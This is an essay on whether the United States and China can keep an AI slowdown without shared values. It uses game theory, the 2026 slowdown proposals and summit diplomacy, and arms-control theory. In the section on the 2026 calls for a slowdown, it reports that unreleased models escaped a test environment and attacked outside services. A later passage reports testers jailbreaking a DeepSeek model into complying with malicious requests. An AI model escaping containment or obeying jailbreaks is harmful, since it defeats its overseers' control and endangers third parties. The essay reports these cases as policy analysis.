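# Can international AI restraint hold among rivals who share few values?

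## The question and where the United States and China stand

In an international slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI), states would agree to slow companies' development of frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, even though each state could go faster and might gain from it. A pause would stop that development temporarily. Either agreement would have to include the United States and China, the two leading powers in AI, whose governments are rivals and disagree about a great deal.

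Many people think AI restraint between rivals cannot work because it requires a value consensus, meaning agreement on political or moral ends, and Washington and Beijing are far from one. Others reply that a shared aversion is enough, since two parties can both want to avoid the same outcome whatever else they want. In the past, hostile states have signed treaties on warships, nuclear weapons and poison gas, and have kept some of them.

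Until recently the question was largely theoretical. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause on the largest AI experiments, but no government imposed one. In 2026 employees and heads of the leading AI companies joined those asking for a slowdown, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed to a regular dialogue on the subject.

### Values, interests, distrust and beliefs about danger

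People who say that America and China "don't share values" are often grouping together four different obstacles. One is a difference in values in the strict sense, which is a disagreement about ends, such as whether citizens should be able to vote a government out. This disagreement underlies the argument that democracies must stay ahead in AI, and inspections and hotlines will not remove it.

States can have conflicting interests without disagreeing about ends. Two states with identical constitutions could each want the stronger army or the larger share of a market. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A democracy in the same position might well refuse too. Companies within one country also race each other. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, explained why in a blog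 post that Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on chips, and expects AI to do this equally well within six months or a year. Liu keeps working anyway, because even if one researcher slacked off, other companies' models "would develop all the same" and end Liu's career.

Later in the post, Liu turns to distrust, saying that the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI cannot be relied on to supply the best AI openly and cheaply. Distrust is an expectation about what the other side will do, or a suspicion about the motives behind its proposals. In September 2026, for example, leaders in both countries dismissed talk of existential danger from AI, but for incompatible reasons. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that President Trump called it a "sick conspiracy"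 to help China, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media called it "fearmongering" to help the United States.

Another obstacle is disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Two governments could agree on every moral question and trust each other completely, and still fail to agree on a slowdown because one of them thought the danger was imaginary. This obstacle may be easier to work around than it looks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, observes that some disputes over slowing AI come from different predictions about what the technology will be able to do, and suggests setting in advance the thresholds that would trigger action. A government that doubts the danger can sign such an agreement because it expects that nobody will ever reach the thresholds.

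### Compliance and the prisoner's dilemma

Compliance is behaviour that conforms to what an agreement requires, whatever the reason for it. A state that never meant to build a larger model complies effortlessly with a ban on building one. Verification is collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties comply, and enforcement is penalising a party that does not. Either can exist without the other, since inspectors may prove a breach that no government is willing to punish, or a breach may go undetected even though a government would punish it.

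Theorists often use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why states need such arrangements. In this game, two players who each choose what is best for themselves end up with a result that both dislike. Suppose that each government decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back or race, and ranks the four possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell is the American ranking and the second is the Chinese.

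| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), by josefely, a writer on the internet forum LessWrong, uses game theory to explain to a general audience why a slowdown by one country alone does not work. Its table scores each outcome, and higher is better. If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and China can reason the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. If one country then slows down alone, it drops from 2 to 1.

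This argument assumes only that each government would rather lead than be level with the other and, if they are level, would rather both be careful than both race; it does not mention values. It is unclear whether Washington and Beijing rank the outcomes this way, and the answer depends heavily on how dangerous they think AI is.

Suppose both come to believe that frontier AI is so hard to control that even winning the race would be worse than slowing down together. The 4 and the 3 then change places, so that joint restraint is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3. Theorists call this different game a stag hunt, or an assurance game. Treat the numbers as amounts, and let *p* be the probability, in Washington's estimate, that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is the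 better choice once *p* exceeds one half. Each government now wants to cooperate if the other does, and distrust is what stops them. (A government convinced that AI would kill everyone, whoever built it, would not need even that much assurance, since it would have nothing to gain by racing.)

Differences in values affect the payoffs. A government that regards its rival's victory as a moral catastrophe will rate holding back alone far below 1. If Washington rated it at −8, the same calculation would require *p* to be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. An agreement can therefore still be possible between rivals with deeply different values, but they need far better evidence about each other before they will risk it.

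In the original dilemma, better evidence about the other side's intentions does not help by itself, because a side that is sure its rival will hold back still gains by cheating. The agreement has to change the payoffs. Cheating raises a side's payoff from 3 to 4, a gain of 1. If the other side detects cheating with probability *q* and then imposes a penalty *c*, cheating is no longer worthwhile when *q* × *c* is greater than 1. With an even chance of detection, the penalty has to be above 2. Verification raises *q*, and enforcement provides *c*. The table leaves out a good deal, most importantly that states deal with each other repeatedly and can resume racing when a rival does.

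### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development means that AI systems do the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. The signatories claimed that the companies are close to fully automating this work, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow it down is a good way to address those risks. They requested the means to slow down, which is a more modest request than asking for a slowdown.

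IFP found the first claim the best supported. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will come by 2028, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has made a simple forecast in which AI does over 99 per cent of the research tasks by 2032. It is less clear that partial automation has already sped up progress. Anthropic measured a faster trend with its own recent Mythos models, but the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration as of August. IFP judges that the case for danger rests more on qualitative argument but is strong enough to justify preparation. It also complains, fairly, that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies. Once a threshold had been passed, IFP's own version would move computing power and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work or wider use of existing AI.

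The debate became public in September. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) dates its start to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. That weekend Anthropic's chief executive published a plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for a change of mind about the pace of AI development. One is AI's growing ability to build its successors, which Amodei thinks has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other is an incident in July in which a group of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei fears that a similar group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models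 reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

Pacing, as Amodei defines it, does not mean halting the training of models. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
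2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They are only a first step toward verification between states. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe an evaluator's report on Anthropic, and that evaluator cannot see what a Chinese laboratory is doing.

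Amodei wants a slowdown that would let the United States keep its lead over China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that in the same essay where Amodei proposes coordination, he also urges Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. The Chinese commerce ministry's hostile reaction is understandable because, in terms of the table, Amodei was offering China joint restraint on condition that it stayed behind.

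People outside Beijing are also suspicious when a front-runner proposes that everyone slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the plan, but Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first. He now describes the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Most of the new detail concerns frontier AI legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic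 had already begun working with embedded evaluators by then.

### The Washington summit and the talks that followed

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Shortly before the visit, teams from the two countries had discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The resulting White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews reports that China's State Council published nearly the same clause the next day, but with the next exchange "in November 2026".

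The two texts use different names for the technology. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence," and the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use that term. The State Council wrote "AI" throughout its clause, as did Xinhua, the official news agency, in *Urgent* (2026).

Neither clause limits what anyone may develop. Treaty scholars measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and by that measure this one is shallow. A state can honour a promise to exchange views while its companies train models as fast as they like. No one quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw a major breakthrough, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, a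 technology policy scholar at Cornell University, says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI as a means of competing, which makes bold joint action very difficult. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump had said earlier in the month.

The incident channel also lacked detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would tell the other. Chinese officials seem to have seen the same gap. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), a commentary from an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, cites someone close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short and that the two countries meant to take up specifics in November. The topics it lists include a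 common definition of "major risk", the deadline for reporting an incident, and what should happen when a side fails to report, which means that even a hotline raises a question of enforcement.

American plans for November were partly similar. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the next meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

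The leaders met on 19 November. The title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up their public positions. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on one point, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The principle covers how armed forces use AI but does not limit the pace of development. Meanwhile, the dispute over chips continued, and new American curbs strained relations again, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

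It is uncertain whether the dialogue held a separate session in November. The leaders' meeting may have served as the promised exchange, officials may have met without publicity, or the session may have been postponed. As late as 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") described the next round as set for that month. In the article, Gilad Abiri proposes that the talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. A rule on this would be the first outcome of the dialogue to place a requirement on AI companies.

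## The view that restraint needs shared values

Gilad Abiri proposes that Washington and Beijing keep a common rule about something both consider vital to their power. Many writers on international politics would expect such a rule to fail, because they think lasting restraint depends on something the parties already share. For some this is a culture, for others a friendly relationship or a form of government. Few of them believe that rivals can never agree on anything.

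### Common culture

Martin Wight, a British scholar of international relations, compared historical systems of states, including those of ancient Greece and modern Europe. In *Systems of States*, published posthumously in 1977, he wrote that one must assume such a system will not arise "without a degree of cultural unity among its members". Buzan (2010), in *Culture and international society*, draws two hypotheses from Wight's text. The first is that states need a shared culture before they can form a society. The second is that a society of states becomes unstable once it has spread beyond the culture in which it began. Wight only hinted at the second, remarking that diplomacy and technology may have "outrun cultural and moral community".

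Wight wrote about the background to treaties, which is how states come to recognise each other, exchange ambassadors and regard promises as binding. The United States and China have done all this for decades, so only the instability hypothesis could count against an agreement between them. That hypothesis strongly influenced the English School, the group of scholars around Wight and Hedley Bull who study how states form a society with its own rules. Buzan recounts that they feared decolonisation had weakened this society by tripling its membership and admitting many cultures on equal terms. An AI agreement could be weak in the same way if its two main parties read the same promise differently or felt little shame at breaking it.

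The hypothesis is hard to test because Wight did not say how much unity is enough. He saw that it could mean a little shared identity among elites or something much deeper across whole populations. American and Chinese diplomats probably meet the weaker standard. If the deeper kind were necessary, it would be hard to explain why airlines from nearly every country follow common rules. History provides little evidence either, since European empires spread their own rules by force, though Buzan suggests Indian Ocean trade before Europeans arrived as a rough model of how rules could have developed among several civilisations without one taking over.

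### Hostility and secrecy

Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the Reagan administration, made the best-known argument against arms control between enemies. In *House of Cards*, Gray (1992) argued that the more strongly states are motivated to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. He called this the arms control paradox. Bauer, writing on conventional arms control after the Cold War, summarizes the "hard realist" version as the view that arms control is impossible when states need it and unnecessary when they can have it.

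On this view, a government that expects a war wants the weapons that would win it and will trade away only those that would not. Once it stops expecting war, it loses interest in the weapons, and a treaty only records what it would have done anyway. Gray restated the point in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms* (1993), where he said the main problem was "the motives of communities to acquire and use" weapons. His example is the Eastern Roman emperor Marcian, who banned arms exports to the barbarians in 455. Gray supposed that the ban only inconvenienced the Huns.

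Gray's paradox is about hostility, which is not the same as a difference in values. China and the Soviet Union were both communist when their troops fought on the border in 1969. Three years later, Mao received Richard Nixon in Beijing because both were worried about Moscow, although neither had moved closer to the other's political beliefs. If Gray is right, states with opposed values can still limit their arms when they do not expect to fight each other.

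The argument also risks being circular. If every treaty between rivals counts as proof that their hostility had already eased, no treaty could count against the paradox. A fair test needs a separate sign of hostility, such as military spending or fighting through allies. Many rivals also fall between Gray's two extremes. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin based *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) on the idea that potential enemies can share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, even while they compete.

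Some of Gray's followers link the problem to regime type. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, contends that the United States keeps to the letter of its treaties, and even their supposed "spirit", while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. Keith Payne's foreword to the study applies Gray's conclusion particularly to authoritarian opponents. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, objects to what he sees as an American habit of assuming that opponents share U.S. goals. Dodge's remedy is a "Red Team", a group to stop negotiators from relying on such assumptions, and he does not advise Washington to stop negotiating. Dodge therefore claims that Washington negotiates badly with authoritarian states, which leaves some room for improvement.

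Dodge is writing about the willingness to cheat. A related argument is that closed regimes can hide cheating more easily, because they can silence the journalists, legislators and disgruntled employees who might expose a secret programme in an open society. Charles Lipson argued in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that democracies can make more credible promises partly because outsiders can watch them decide.

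This asymmetry affects how large the penalties for cheating must be. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating brought a gain of 1, so a penalty deters only if it is larger than 1 divided by the chance of detection. Suppose Beijing would detect nine in ten American breaches, and Washington only three in ten Chinese breaches. A penalty of 1.2 would then deter Washington, but deterring Beijing would take one above 3.3. An agreement with equal penalties might therefore restrain only the more open side.

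This is a serious problem for an AI slowdown, but its cause is secrecy, and inspection can reduce secrecy without changing anyone's political values. Secrecy and values are still partly linked, since a regime that depends on secrecy at home has more to fear from inspectors. But a democratic government does not make its companies transparent either. The OpenAI models that attacked outside services in July were unreleased, and the public could not examine them beforehand.

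### Agreements that last only while the balance of power does

The American political philosopher John Rawls described a different weakness. *Political Liberalism* (1993) asks how citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies could live under one constitution for generations. They might accept it as a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each group keeps because it isn't strong enough to get a better one. Rawls compares this to a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Each keeps the treaty out of self-interest, partly to protect its reputation, but either may pursue its aims at the other's expense if circumstances change. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe were in a similar position. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion, so a faction that became dominant would have had little reason to keep tolerating the other.

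Rawls contrasted this with an overlapping consensus, in which each group finds moral reasons within its own doctrine for supporting the same political principles. The reasons can differ between groups, as long as each group would still support the principles if it became dominant.

A slowdown between the United States and China would almost certainly begin as a modus vivendi, and AI could quickly upset the balance of power it depends on. A government might keep to a limit because its rival could match any move, but it would lose that reason if its own researchers found a much cheaper way to train powerful systems. Of the arguments that shared values matter, this is the most troubling for AI restraint.

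This view is weaker against a short agreement than a permanent one. Rawls was concerned with stability over generations, while Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. A limit on development also slows the changes in power that would undermine it, provided that both sides observe it and neither gains much by other means, such as better chips. Rawls also thought that religious toleration had begun as a modus vivendi and that people came to support it on principle after living under it for a long time. If so, agreement on principles can come after a working arrangement, and rivals may be wrong to insist on it beforehand.

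### The argument that democracies must lead

In the debate about AI, people usually appeal to values when arguing about who should be ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this argument in full. It claims that the political systems that build the most capable AI will shape the rules for its use, and the company wants elected governments to have that responsibility. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people have limited how far the rulers could go. Powerful AI might do the work instead. It would also matter in war, because an armed force could field a new capability within weeks.

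Anthropic therefore wants tighter controls on the chips China can obtain, and action against distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. It thinks these measures could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate them.

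All this is compatible with an agreement. Anthropic supports safety talks with China because some risks threaten both China and the United States. It calls a lead "a fundamental prerequisite" for obtaining favourable terms from authoritarian states, and thinks safety talks have the best prospects when the American advantage is large. Neither claim requires China to become a democracy first. Amodei's 2026 essays also call for both coordination and preserving the lead.

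Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, gives a bleaker description of Beijing in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee. Chhabra writes that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek coexistence with the United States and wants "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies, and uses this to argue for controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If Chhabra is right about the Party's aims, Beijing values being ahead far more than being level, which makes cheating more tempting and an agreement harder to sustain. An agreement could still be possible, because even a government bent on dominance could prefer joint restraint to an AI that nobody controls.

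Anthropic also presents evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety evaluations. When American government testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get round models' safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. These figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but they measure safety practice, which Beijing could change by regulation without changing its political system. Anthropic has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its competitors.

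The effect of a lead on the chances of agreement is less clear than Anthropic suggests. A country 18 months ahead can slow down, spend six months on safety, and still be in front. But a larger gap makes a freeze less attractive to the country behind, and Salib expects Beijing to refuse permanent second place. The measures that create the lead can also increase hostility, which according to Gray makes arms control impossible. And Anthropic describes the competition as a contest with no finish line, so it is hard to say when the leader would be far enough ahead to negotiate.

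### Three versions of the claim

Some writers hold that ideological differences rule out an agreement, but they usually mean a very ambitious one. *What Great Powers Make It* (2013), an article on cyberspace, reports Adam Segal and Matthew Waxman's view that a worldwide, comprehensive cybersecurity treaty is "a pipe dream" because the great powers have different ideologies and priorities. The National Interest's *Collective Security Is America's Only Hope* disputes a similar argument by Michael Mazarr and Hal Brands, who list "some ideological commonality" among the preconditions for collective security. Under collective security, states promise to act together against any aggressor, which requires much more of them than limiting one activity does.

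A comprehensive treaty on cyberspace would also have to settle a disagreement about values. Beijing treats some foreign political content online as a security threat, and Washington calls blocking it censorship. An AI treaty that regulated what chatbots may say about politics would run into the same dispute, but a cap on the computing power companies use to train a model would mostly avoid it.

The most demanding version of the view that restraint needs shared values is that the parties must share political values, such as a belief in elected government. A counterexample would be an agreement between states with opposed political systems that required each to give something up, and that both kept even when they could have gained by cheating. Their values must also have stayed opposed while the agreement lasted, because otherwise a defender of the view could reply that the values converged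 first.

A narrower version of this view holds that restraint requires only shared principles for AI, such as fairness or human control. It would be false if two governments with incompatible principles kept a limit on AI. No such limit exists yet, so the closest evidence must come from other technologies. Shared principles alone are clearly not enough. The United States and China both endorsed the G20's AI principles in 2019. In 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI, but companies in both countries went on building more capable systems.

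The least demanding version of this view is that the parties need only want to avoid the same outcome. The American political scientist Robert Jervis took a similar position in "Security Regimes" (1982). He defined a security regime as the principles, rules and norms under which states restrain themselves in the belief that others will do the same. Such a regime requires that the great powers prefer a regulated environment to one in which each looks after itself, that each believes the others also value mutual security, that none thinks expansion is the best route to safety, and that all regard war and going it alone as costly. None of these conditions involves democracy or culture. His example was the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers moderated their rivalry after the Napoleonic wars. He did not think superpower relations in 1982 qualified, because the rules between the two sides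 reflected only their power and immediate interests.

Even a shared aversion may not be strictly necessary. A state that does not fear the outcome might keep an agreement because others pay it to, or threaten it, and such a case would refute the weakest version of the view. A shared aversion is also not always sufficient. Jervis observed that the superpowers' common wish to avoid all-out war did not guarantee cooperation, since one side could avoid the war by giving way and the other could take advantage of this. To represent this situation in the table of American and Chinese rankings, we would swap the 1 and the 2, so that racing against a racing rival becomes the worst result. In this game, which theorists call chicken, a government that expects its rival to give way will race.

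Whether AI resembles a game of chicken depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from companies cutting corners to beat each other, one country could remove much of the danger by dropping out of the race, so each would wait for the other to do so. If any sufficiently capable system is dangerous no matter who builds it, one country dropping out only delays the disaster, so neither can avoid it by waiting for the other to drop out. A shared aversion to disaster is a better basis for agreement in the second situation, but only if both governments believe they are in it.

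One sound counterexample disproves the claim that restraint needs shared values, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that shared values make agreements more likely to last. Suppose that 80 per cent of agreements between like-minded states survive. If values made no difference, 80 per cent of those between rivals would survive too; if values mattered a great deal, perhaps 40 per cent would. One surviving agreement between rivals is twice as probable on the first assumption as on the second, so it should only double the odds in favour of the first. Settling the matter would require comparing many similarly demanding agreements, because rivals may sign mainly the easy ones.

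### Agreement without shared reasons

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what he called incompletely theorized agreements, an idea that offers a reply to the first two versions. People often agree on what to do in a particular case while disagreeing about the theory that justifies it. One person wants to protect an endangered species because nature has value in itself, and another because the species might yield a medicine. They can support the same law without settling their dispute. Rawls hoped that people who disagreed about particulars could find common ground in more abstract principles. Sunstein pointed out that people who disagree about principles can also find common ground in particular cases.

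*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control, which are disarmament, stability and advantage. It argues that successful agreements have served several of these aims without any firm consensus on which was the real one. Its main case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. The treaty's creators and supporters advanced all three aims at once. Dodge regards the treaty as a mistake because Moscow went on to expand its nuclear forces. The case is therefore better evidence that people can agree on a rule for different reasons than that the rule will do what they all hoped.

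*Bridging the Gap* (2021) applies Sunstein's idea to AI policy. It suggests that researchers who worry about AI's immediate harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers could support some of the same policies. Similar logic applies to governments, though they are further apart than researchers. Washington might accept a limit on automated AI research because it fears losing control of the systems, and Beijing because it fears that an American company will use them to get too far ahead.

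Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues made the case for cooperation between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They argued that misunderstandings do more to undermine trust, relative to fundamental disagreements, than people often suppose. They thought cooperation was still possible where real disagreements remain, because countries do not need common standards in every area of AI and can sometimes agree on a practical matter while disagreeing about abstract values. This is convincing for much of AI ethics, where a country may gain little by breaking an agreement. It is less reassuring about a limit on frontier AI, because two governments can understand each other well and still both be tempted to cheat.

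Agreements without shared reasons are also weak when a case arises that the rule does not cover. People who agree on the rule's purpose can ask what that purpose requires. Where they disagree, a judge can decide in Sunstein's setting, but no judge has that authority over Washington and Beijing. AI changes so fast that unforeseen cases would come up often. If a new method let companies train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, a government that feared losing control of AI would want to lower the cap at once. A government that had signed to keep its rival from pulling ahead might prefer to leave the cap alone, particularly if its own researchers had found the method. The two could agree in advance on a procedure for changing the cap, but they would have to agree on who gets a vote.

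## The view that restraint needs the threat of punishment

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on who could change a cap on computing power, each might still gain by secretly exceeding it. Supporters of the enforcement view argue that a demanding agreement lasts only if a government that cheats loses more than it gains. They think shared values matter much less, because a government can detest its rival and still keep to a limit for fear of the rival's response.

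Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made an influential case for this view in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were answering scholars who had noticed that states generally keep their treaties although hardly anyone punishes those that don't. Those scholars concluded that punishment matters little and that most breaches come from unclear rules or lack of capacity. Downs and his co-authors accepted that compliance was high but thought it proved very little.

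### Easy treaties and easy music

They explained why with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who has supported cuts to music teaching wants to know whether the cuts did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals only enrich music teachers. But she has not considered what the orchestras were playing, and one with little time to rehearse can avoid embarrassment by choosing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

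States also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they seldom spend years on one that they expect everyone to break. Because of this selection, the treaties that exist are not a fair sample of those that states could have made. High compliance might mean that states would keep any agreement without being threatened, or it might mean that they sign only agreements that need few threats.

Getting around this problem requires a measure of how difficult a treaty is to keep. Ideally, the depth of cooperation would be the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation that a treaty captures. Nobody knows what perfect cooperation would achieve, so Downs and colleagues instead defined depth as how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it. They suggested estimating what states would have done from the situation at the time of signing or from the trend beforehand. The two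 estimates can differ greatly. If a country's tariffs were already falling by two points a year, a treaty requiring a ten-point cut over five years looks deep by the first method but has no depth by the second.

Other political scientists have tried to separate the effects of a treaty from the effects of choosing to join it. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) studied a monetary treaty and asked whether states comply because of their legal commitment or because of the conditions that led them to sign. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that selection is a problem but disputed von Stein's conclusions, arguing that treaties can screen and constrain at the same time. An AI cap might likewise attract mainly governments that already meant to stay below it, and still restrain them if their plans later changed.

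*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) offers more direct evidence, from fifty multilateral environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or provided only for non-binding arbitration, ten referred explicitly to sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement, and five were too vague to classify. Downs and two co-workers scored each agreement for its level of enforcement and for how much states' behaviour had changed since it was made. The two scores had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

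Downs calls the measure of depth crude. It counts the change that followed an agreement, so strong enforcement may itself have raised the score, which would still support the enforcement view. But states may both write strict penalties and change their behaviour most when they care most about a problem, in which case the penalties might have added little. The absence of punishments doesn't settle the matter either because, as Downs points out, nobody has to carry out a threat that works.

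Following one area over time avoids some of these difficulties. From 1954 to 1978 governments tried to limit the oil that tankers deliberately discharged at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit or more. They then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo. Port authorities could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. Downs and colleagues regard this as a success for enforcement, though they accept that openness was also critical. An inspector can find a missing tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the penalty.

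Trade rules followed a similar course. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the losing side in a dispute could veto the ruling against it, and member states authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to liberalise trade further in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose members can retaliate after a ruling unless all of them agree to reject it. The negotiators evidently thought the deeper agreement needed stronger enforcement. They may have been mistaken, but they knew well how tempted their own governments would be to break the rules.

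### Why the temptation grows faster than the benefit

Downs and colleagues used a model of tariffs to show why deeper agreements should need more punishment. Two governments each want to protect their industries and want the other's tariff to be low. Without a treaty, both charge 100 per cent. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same amount and leaves both governments better off, but either could do better still by raising its own tariff again, until the other reacted.

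A small tariff cut creates little temptation to cheat. Before the treaty, each government had chosen the tariff that suited it best, and a small departure from that choice does it little harm, just as one step from the top of a rounded hill takes you down very little. Reversing a small cut therefore gains a government almost nothing, while the other side's cut brings it a real benefit. Larger cuts are more tempting to reverse. In a simplified version of the model in an appendix, the gain from cheating on equal cuts grows with the square of the cut, so doubling the cut quadruples the temptation, while the benefit of the treaty at first grows only in proportion to the cut.

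AI may be similar. A laboratory that postpones a training run for a week loses little, but one that postpones it for a year could lose customers and staff to a competitor. The comparison fails if a small breach can bring a large reward. If a slightly bigger model could do all of a laboratory's research, laboratories would be very tempted to break even a modest cap on model size.

The model assumes a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that a government values a benefit in the next period at 95 per cent of the same benefit now. The punishment is a return to high tariffs. For a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even endless punishment cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. That figure depends on the payoffs chosen for the model and does not apply to AI. The ceiling itself is more important,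 because it means there can be agreements that would benefit both sides but cannot be sustained by this kind of threat.

### How much punishment a limit needs

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates where the ceiling comes from. Suppose that cheating brings a one-time gain *G*. The other side notices, and from the next period it punishes the cheater for *T* periods, each of which costs the cheater *L*. Let *δ* be the weight that the cheater puts on the next period. The first period of punishment then counts as *δL*, the second as *δ*²*L*, and so on. Adding these up, cheating does not pay if

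*G* ≤ *L* × *δ*(1 − *δ*ᵀ)/(1 − *δ*)

The table sets *L* at 1 and gives the number of periods of punishment needed to deter cheating.

| Gain from cheating (*G*) | *δ* = 0.80 | *δ* = 0.95 | *δ* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | no length is enough | 15 | 11 |
| 18 | no length is enough | 58 | 20 |
| 20 | no length is enough | no length is enough | 23 |

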